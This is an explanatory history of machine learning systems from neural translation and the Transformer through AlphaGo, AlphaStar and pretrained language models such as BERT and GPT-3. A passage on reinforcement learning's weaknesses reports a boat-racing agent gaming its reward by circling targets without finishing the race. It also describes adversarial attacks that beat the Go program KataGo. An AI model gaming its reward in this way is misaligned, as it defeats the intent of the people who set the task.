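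Another of the team's experiments suggests that a higher BLEU score may not mean better translations. The team trained some networks further by reinforcement learning, using a measure closely related to BLEU as the reward. This raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but its human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample was small, but the team left reinforcement learning out of its production tests.

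### The Transformer

A recurrent network must process words one at a time, so it uses graphics processors inefficiently. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed recurrence and kept attention. Its model, the Transformer, combines information from every word directly with every other word, and does this for all positions at the same time.

From its current list of numbers, each word computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the list by three learned tables of weights. Stacked into tables Q, K and V for the whole sentence, they give

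Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a query. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" to explain the idea. For a small worked example, take only "river", "bank" and "crossing", and let the query for "bank" be (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
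| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| crossing | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

The result for "bank" is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.090 × (0, 0) = (0.79, 0.12). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have changed from an even mixture of the two to mostly water. The numbers that real networks learn rarely have such clear meanings. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate, because with very large scores softmax puts nearly all the weight on one word and softmax's slope is close to zero.

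The standard Transformer runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, with different weights, and passes the combined result through a small ordinary network. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers. The decoder also uses the encoder's output, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' design, and gives zero weight to later words in the output sentence. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model gives each word numbers that encode its position. The design borrows rectified linear units, dropout and shortcut connections from image classifiers.

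For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer uses about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With 30 words and 512 numbers per word, the recurrent layer uses about 17 times as many operations, but the attention layer uses more once the text is longer than 512 words.

| System | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 20.7 |
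| Bahdanau and colleagues, no attention | 17.82 | – |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, attention and longer training | 28.45 | – |
| Sutskever and colleagues, one network | 30.59 | – |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five networks | 34.81 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, one network | 38.95 | 24.61 |
| Wu and colleagues, eight networks | 41.16 | 26.30 |
| Vaswani and colleagues, small Transformer | 38.1 | 27.3 |
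| Vaswani and colleagues, large Transformer | 41.8 | 28.4 |

The Transformer's improvement over earlier systems is clearer in German than in French. The best earlier German system, an average of several convolutional networks, had scored 26.36. The small Transformer beat it after twelve hours of training on eight processors, with about a twentieth of the computing. For French, Vaswani and colleagues give a score of 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The best earlier average had scored 41.29, so the Transformer set a record only if the higher figure is right. They estimated that the large model used about a sixth of the computing that a single Google network from 2016 had needed for French.

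General language models eventually overtook specialised translation networks. In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, Dranch (2025) reported that general models outscored dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL on every task.

### Parsing as translation

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, usually as a tree of phrases within phrases. For decades, specialists had built programs for this task alone. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues wrote each tree as a string of brackets and labels, then trained a network designed for translation to turn sentences into such strings. The network had no parts specific to grammar, yet it produced unbalanced brackets in only 0.8% to 1.5% of cases.

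F1, the usual score, combines the share of the program's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it found. After training on the standard set of 40,000 sentences, a network without attention scored below 70, one with attention scored 88.3, and five with attention, averaged together, scored 90.5. The established BerkeleyParser scored 90.4. To beat the best previous score of 92.4, Vinyals and colleagues needed about 11 million more sentences, all of which two existing parsers had labelled identically. A single network then reached 92.5.

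The general method therefore took over the task with help from the specialised programs it was replacing. Its advantage was also narrow, and on text from the web it scored 84.6, slightly below the 84.8 of a BerkeleyParser that had also been trained on a large automatically labelled collection. Three years later the Transformer scored 91.3 when trained on the 40,000 sentences alone, with hardly any adjustment for parsing, although a network designed around grammar still held the record at 93.3.

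### Boxes and pixels

Object detection also requires structured outputs, because a system must draw a box around every object in an image and name it. Progress on PASCAL VOC, the main detection benchmark, was slow from 2010 to 2012, and researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to that benchmark.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, settled the argument with a system called R-CNN. An older program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a fixed size, runs it through a network like AlexNet, and uses the network's 4,096 output numbers to score the region for each class. When regions overlap heavily, it keeps the highest-scoring one. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled boxes to train such a network from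 scratch, so the team first trained it on ImageNet's labels and then fine-tuned it on the boxes. The fine-tuning raised detection accuracy by eight percentage points.

The benchmark's measure, mean average precision, is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 test, compared with 40.4% for the previous leader. Without a later step that adjusts the boxes, R-CNN scored 50.2%, compared with 35.1% for an older system that used the same proposed regions. Most of the gain therefore came from the network's features. On ImageNet's detection task, R-CNN's lead was smaller, 31.4% against 24.3%, because most of its rivals there already used convolutional networks.

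Segmentation requires a label for every pixel. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) converted existing classifiers to this task by treating their last layers as filters that slide across the picture. The network then outputs a coarse grid of labels instead of a single label. Further layers enlarge the grid to full size and add detail from earlier in the network. The loss is the classification loss summed over all pixels.

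Segmentation scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions. If a horse covers 100 pixels and a network marks 100 pixels as horse, 80 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 120 pixels and the overlap is 80 out of 120, or 67%. The fully convolutional network averaged 62.2% over the classes of PASCAL VOC 2012, against 51.6% for the previous best system, and took about 0.2 seconds per image instead of 50. An improved version reached 67.2% in the journal article by Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), also called *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. Imprecise outlines lower the score only slightly, since even labels at an eighth of the full resolution could score 96.4%.

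This network does not use the chain rule of probability, and the label of one pixel does not directly affect the label of the next. Neighbouring pixels mostly get the same label because their labels depend on nearly the same part of the picture. Choosing each word independently would do more harm in translation, where a sentence has many good translations and mixing words from two of them can produce nonsense.

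### The same training signal

All these systems still learned mainly from inputs paired with correct answers, and gradient descent still minimised a classification loss, now summed over words or pixels. The two image systems started from the weights of ImageNet classifiers. The change from classification to structured prediction was therefore a change in the output, and it made much more existing data usable as labels.

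Unlabelled text played a small part in these systems. Vinyals and colleagues first trained their parser's word representations on ten billion words of plain text, but this raised F1 by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their network without the 418 million words of single-language text that their phrase-based baseline used. They noted that a much larger collection of such text could be used to pretrain an encoder, but did not try it.

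## Landmark systems trained by self-play, 2015 to 2019

In many tasks nobody knows the correct answer at each step, unlike in translation or photo labelling, where people can supply it. DeepMind, a London research company that Google bought in 2014, showed that a deep network could learn such tasks from rewards alone. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1980s. Each network received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and no information about the rules. The reward was +1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss.

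The network, which the team named DQN, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s. This is the total reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting slightly less. Training moves each estimate towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, an action earns a reward of 1, and the network values the best next action at 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5, gradient descent raises that estimate.

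The target depends on the network's own estimates, which change during training, and earlier researchers had found that such training could become unstable. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores its latest million frames and trains on random samples of them, so that a long run of similar screens cannot dominate. The program also takes random actions to discover moves it would otherwise never try. At first it always acts randomly, and later it does so one time in ten.

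DQN used the same design and settings for every game. It beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version, described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, covered 49 games and got more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It failed at games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. Random actions almost never produce such a series. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting the program from points that human players had reached. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs did not succeed on all 57 games in the usual set until 2020.

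### Where self-play gets its data

Programmers set the difficulty of an Atari game, but in a two-player game it depends on the opponent. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it gets stronger as the learner improves. Each game of Go produces about 150 positions, the move played in each, and a winner, all without human labels.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay close, and close games provide the most information. The result of a game between equals provides one bit, compared with about 0.08 bits against an opponent who wins 99% of the time, because the learner then loses almost regardless of what it does.

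TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, had already become stronger than the best human players by playing itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts were less successful, so many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead players into a wide variety of positions. Mnih and colleagues suggested in 2013 that two decades of hardware improvements, together with modern deep networks, might change the outcome.

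Self-play works only if a computer can simulate the task quickly, because the learner needs a vast number of games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played 4.9 million games in three days. The rules must also determine who won, since human judges could not keep up. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's method as most directly suited to zero-sum games of perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so two copies of the program cannot both gain by cooperating. With perfect information, both players see the whole position.

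### AlphaGo

Go meets these conditions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. For chess the same estimate gives about 10¹²³. A Go program can't examine every sequence, so it has to consider only promising moves and judge positions before the game is over.

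*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo did both. Its policy network, which proposes moves, was first trained as an ordinary classifier to predict a strong human player's move from the board position. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

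The team then improved a copy of this network by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. After each game, training made every move by the winner more probable and every move by the loser less probable. Many good moves occur in lost games, so any single correction may be wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

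A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so a complete game contains little independent information. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

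During play, the program used tree search to combine the networks. It repeatedly simulated a line of moves from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first was the average evaluation of the positions already reached through that move. The second was a bonus that was larger for moves to which the policy network assigned a higher probability, and that shrank as the program visited the move more often. At the end of the line, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the finish using a much simpler method of choosing moves. It then updated the averages along the line. When its time was up, it played the move it had visited most.

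AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves. Self-play therefore contributed to the finished program mainly through the value network.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games. Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Brundage also cautions against treating the result as a triumph of general learning, because the search used some hand-made features, the team included Go experts, and the program ran on far more hardware than its rivals. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

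### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. A single network takes the position s and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training starts with random weights and repeats four steps.

For each move of a self-play game, the program first runs a search of 1,600 simulations. The search works much as AlphaGo's did, but uses v alone to judge new positions. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

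It then records the position and π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.

Next it trains the network on random positions from the latest 500,000 games, using the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the squared error of the predicted result, and the second is the cross-entropy loss used in classification, with the search supplying the labels.

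Finally, it repeats the process with the new weights. The new network plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it as the source of training games if it wins more than 55% of them. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

The table shows one update for a hypothetical position with only three legal moves. To keep the example simple, the step size of 0.1 is applied directly to v and to the scores that determine p, not to the weights that produce them.

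| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the update | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Visits in the search | 320 | 1,120 | 160 | – |
| Training target (π or z) | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 | +1 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.300 | −0.400 | 0.100 | −1.60 |
| Network after the update | 0.487 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.36 |

Before the update, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the move term is −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 1.14, so the loss is 1.78. After the update, the loss is 1.53. If the player had lost the game, the value would have fallen instead, but the move probabilities would have changed in the same way, because π comes from the search and not from the game's result. A good move in a lost game therefore still gets credit, which was not possible in the original AlphaGo's self-play step.

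After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The team also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This comparison is better evidence of the effect of the training data than the 100–0 match, which also reflected AlphaGo Zero's better network design. In a separate test on fixed data, switching to a ResNet-like design added over 600 Elo points, a lead that means winning about 97% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

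A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, used the same algorithm but trained first on human games. AlphaGo Zero still received some knowledge from people, including the rules, the scoring system and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

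### Chess and shogi

DeepMind removed the assumption about symmetry and applied nearly the same program, now called AlphaZero, to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

| Opponent, 100 games each | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
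|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were leading programs that judged positions using specialists' rules. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although this training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games. During play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network had to select much better lines to examine.

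Chess players objected that the match had restricted Stockfish, for example by fixing its time at one minute per move. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match played under more usual conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. The chess result was therefore sound, and it showed that the method did not depend on peculiarities of Go.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players act continuously and cannot see most of what their opponents do. OpenAI, an American AI company, chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its program, OpenAI Five. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, each with thousands of possible actions. A recurrent network chose the actions without tree search,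 and a separate copy of it controlled each character. The program played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

A win or loss alone would have given very little feedback on 20,000 decisions, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources, and subtracted the rewards the opposing team earned.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019, after eight times as much training, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. By then it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, but found that it needed greater scale instead.

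The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out several items. Hand-written rules determined some choices, such as what to buy, and the program received data directly from the game instead of from screen images. When OpenAI tried training with 25 heroes, the program's play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players but improved too slowly to reach professional level in time.

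OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding 3,140 wins in games that players abandoned, it won 99.0%. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

In StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that trains only against its latest version can go round such a cycle without getting better. To avoid this, DeepMind trained its program, AlphaStar, as a league of agents. The main agents played themselves and past versions of all the agents, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the league.

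AlphaStar also began with human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using the example of flying units. A program that has learned to fight on the ground does worse when it first builds aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well. Imitating human games gave AlphaStar a range of strategies from the start, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discouraged it from straying too far from them. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players.

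In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the matches were limited to one of the game's three races and one map, and AlphaStar could view all visible units without moving the camera. Each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera, though that prototype had trained for only seven days.

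The final version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days, played all three races, used the game's camera and acted within speed limits approved by a professional player. It ranked above 99.8% of human players in anonymous online games. That put it in the highest league but did not show that it could beat the best players. Vinyals and colleagues also note that anonymous games do not measure how well it would do against an opponent who studied it over repeated matches.

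### Fragile training and hidden weaknesses

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, criticised the wider field in a 2018 essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. A leading Atari program needed about 83 hours of play to match human performance on games that people learn in minutes. Results also depended heavily on chance. In one simple balancing task, three of ten training runs failed, though the runs differed only in their random starting numbers. Programs could also earn rewards without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game, one program collected points by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

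Irpan named conditions that make success more likely, including nearly unlimited experience, a reward that a program cannot game, and the option of self-play. AlphaGo had all of these, so its success did not contradict the critique. But Irpan also described agents that learned a laser-tag game by playing each other, then played badly against agents from another training run.

Strong Go programs had a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to attack KataGo, a freely available program that learned by methods like AlphaGo Zero's. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though they did not play Go well. The most effective attack got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until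 it was too late. Human experts learned to use this attack without a computer's help.

Such positions rarely arise when strong programs play each other, so self-play had given KataGo little practice with them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the convolutional network with a Transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A program's wins over top players and its own earlier versions are therefore poor evidence that it can withstand an opponent looking for flaws, though they are good evidence of its strength against normal play.

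### Why self-play stayed in games

Most work that people wanted from AI could not be simulated as accurately as a game of Go. A computer could play millions of games against itself, but it could not simulate customers or patients realistically enough to learn from them. OpenAI acknowledged that its method needed so much experience that it could be impractical outside games and simulations. Some tasks were exceptions because their physics was easy enough to simulate. For example, OpenAI trained a program in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, then ran it on a real hand.

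Scoring was another obstacle, because no rule decides which of two essays or translations is better. Automatic scores were an unreliable substitute, as Google's translation team had found in 2016. Human judges could have compared the outputs, but not at the pace of self-play, which had produced 4.9 million games in three days.

Open-ended tasks also gave an untrained network almost nothing to learn from. Two players making random moves in Go eventually finish the game, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero received useful results from the start. But random words almost never form a useful answer, so nearly every attempt would receive the same low reward. AlphaStar had faced a milder form of this problem and needed human games to overcome it. Researchers could apply self-play to language only after they had networks that already wrote well.

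The skills did not carry over between tasks either. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network trained from random weights. To use this approach, a company with hundreds of language tasks would have had to build a simulator and a scoring rule for each one.

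## Landmark systems built on pretraining, 2018 to 2022

In next-word prediction, the text contains the correct answers, so training needs no simulator or judge. Learning from unlabelled data was an old idea by 2018, and it had already fallen out of favour once.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The pretraining of 2006 worked one layer at a time. Researchers trained the first layer to capture patterns in unlabelled inputs, for example by making each input recoverable from the layer's outputs. They then fixed that layer, trained a second layer on its outputs, and continued to the top. Finally, they trained the whole network on labelled examples. Pretraining gave gradient descent a good starting point, and *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* notes that later research found it also reduced overfitting. By 2012, rectified linear units, dropout and larger labelled collections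 had made the extra step largely unnecessary.

Vision researchers kept a form of pretraining that used labels. They trained a network on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with one for their own task, and continued training on a much smaller set of pictures. The early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any photograph, so the network only had to learn what was specific to the new task from the smaller set. R-CNN, a 2013 object detector, used this method.

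Language researchers had no equivalent of ImageNet, but they had word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for one word from the words that appear near it in unlabelled text. Words with similar uses get similar lists. By the mid-2010s most language systems used word vectors, but only as the first layer of a network, and the layers above it still started with random weights. Each word also had just one list, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a financial institution.

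In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le pretrained the whole network. They trained an LSTM either to predict the next word of a text or to read a text and reproduce it, then started a classifier from the resulting weights. One test was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and another 50,000 without labels. An LSTM with random starting weights got 13.50% wrong, and one that started from word vectors got 10.00% wrong. Pretraining on next-word prediction lowered the error to 7.64%, and pretraining on reproducing the text lowered it to 7.24%. The best earlier method had an error of 7.42%, so the record fell by only 0.18 percentage points, too little to stand out on a leaderboard.

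Another of their experiments, on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, was a better clue. Pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. Another team had reached a lower error, 14.6%, but had used 215,154 extra labelled phrases, while the Amazon reviews needed no labelling. A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) initialized an encoder with weights from one language model and a decoder with weights from another.

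### Two prediction tasks

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to text. In next-word prediction, its loss is

L = −Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the i-th token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can see. This is the loss of the translation networks without the foreign sentence.

Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe, learned mainly from masked-word prediction. The training program hides some tokens, and the model has to recover them from the words on both sides:

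L = −Σ log P(uᵢ | altered text), summed over the chosen tokens only.

When a model uses context from both sides of a word, hiding that word keeps the model from copying the answer. Otherwise, after one layer of attention, the word's neighbours would carry information about it, and the model could recover the word from them.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The probabilities below are invented.

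| Task | Word to predict | Visible words | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | dog | my | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Next word | is | my dog | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Next word | hairy | my dog is | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Masked word | dog | my … is hairy | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The words "is hairy" make "dog" much easier to guess. In next-word prediction, the average loss over the three words is 3.84. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 46, which corresponds to an even choice among that many words. OpenAI's first GPT model reached a perplexity of 18.4 on the books it trained on.

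BERT's training program chooses 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a marker for a hidden word and 10% with a random word, as in "my dog is apple", and leaves 10% unchanged. Because the marker never appears in real use, the model also has to learn from ordinary words that may or may not be correct. BERT predicts only the chosen tokens, so a passage of 512 tokens gives it about 77 predictions to learn from, compared with about 512 for a next-word model.

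In both tasks, a program creates the questions and answers by itself. BERT's training text contains 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. A single pass through it yields roughly 500 million hidden words, about 400 times the number of labels in the ImageNet contest. Hiding different words creates new questions from the same text.

### Four systems in one year

Four systems released between January and October 2018 gave researchers reason to adopt pretraining. One was ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, which improved on word vectors by giving each word a list of numbers that depends on its sentence. The word "bank", for example, gets different lists in "river bank" and "bank account". To produce these lists, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained one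 LSTM to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, on about 30 million sentences, and combined the internal states of the two. Researchers could add the lists to an existing system, which learned how much weight to give each layer of ELMo.

Peters and colleagues did this for six tasks and set a record on each. On SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8, which cut errors by about a quarter. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy rose only from 88.0% to 88.7%. Because the surrounding system stayed the same, the gains came from the pretrained features.

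*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) introduced ULMFiT, which adapted a whole pretrained network to a new task, as vision researchers did with networks trained on ImageNet. Howard and Ruder started with an LSTM trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They gave it the same training on text from the target task, then trained it on labelled examples, unfreezing its layers gradually so that it did not forget what it had learned. The same design beat specialised systems on six text classification tasks. Its error on IMDB reviews was 4.6%, against 7.24% for Dai and Le's system, although *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

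For GPT, OpenAI replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer Transformer and trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, whose long passages helped it learn to use distant context. To fine-tune it, the team added one output layer and rewrote each task's input as a single string. When the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, the string contained both sentences with a separator between them. GPT set records on 9 of 12 tasks and beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points at choosing the right ending for a story. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also tried transferring only some of the pretrained layers and found that each additional layer improved the results, which showed that the model had learned more than good word vectors.

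BERT beat GPT within months. Both teams entered GLUE, a collection of language tasks with an overall score.

| GLUE task | Labelled examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
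| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| Is one sentence a paraphrase? (MRPC) | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

BERT's official GLUE score was 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT. These scores are lower than the averages in the table because they include a ninth task, which had a known flaw in its construction and on which no system had done better than always giving the most common answer. GPT lost to older systems on four of the other eight tasks, including three of the four with the fewest examples, the exception being CoLA. BERT had the best score on all eight, and two of its largest leads over the older systems were on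 CoLA and RTE, which both had few labeled examples.

Besides using a different training task from GPT, BERT trained on four times as much text, and its large version had about three times as many weights. To isolate the effect of the task, Devlin and colleagues trained two networks of GPT's size on the same data, one to predict masked words and the other to predict text from left to right. The masked version scored 83.9 against 82.1 on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, and 87.9 against 77.8 on SQuAD, where a word's meaning often depends on what follows. Seeing the text on both sides of a word therefore helped a great deal in finding answers in a passage, but it explains only part of BERT's lead on GLUE.

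On SQuAD, the best combination of BERT networks scored 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. On a second version, which includes questions the passage does not answer, BERT scored 83.1, below the human score of 89.5.

Using BERT took little computing power, which also helped it spread. Pretraining the large version took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips, but Google released the weights, so anyone could repeat every result in the paper with at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single cloud processor. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes what followed as a "gold rush" towards larger language models.

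### GPT-2, GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Fine-tuning still needed thousands of labelled examples for every task. OpenAI next tested whether a language model could do without them. GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, 2019), had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Its developers gave it each task only as text to continue. It could translate a little between French and English, although they had tried to remove other languages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. But it correctly answered just 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, and on a test of conversations about a passage it scored more than 35 points below the best system of the following year.

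GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same design and trained the model on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. They tested it with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one solved example added (one-shot), and with as many examples as fit into its input of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Performing a task from instructions or examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. For example, if the input contains several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the most probable continuation is that word in French.

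The LAMBADA test shows why examples help. The model must supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the input indicates that the passage ends there, so an ordinary language model gives some of its probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank and included solved examples, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
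|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight harder language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| English to French | Translation (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading tests | 46.8 | 90.0 |
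| DROP | Reading that requires arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC | Same word, same meaning? | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 did best on recalling facts and completing text, and worst on comparing two passages or reasoning closely about one. It did no better than chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that these weaknesses arose partly because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT-style models use context from both directions. Judged only by benchmark records, fine-tuning was still the better method in 2020.

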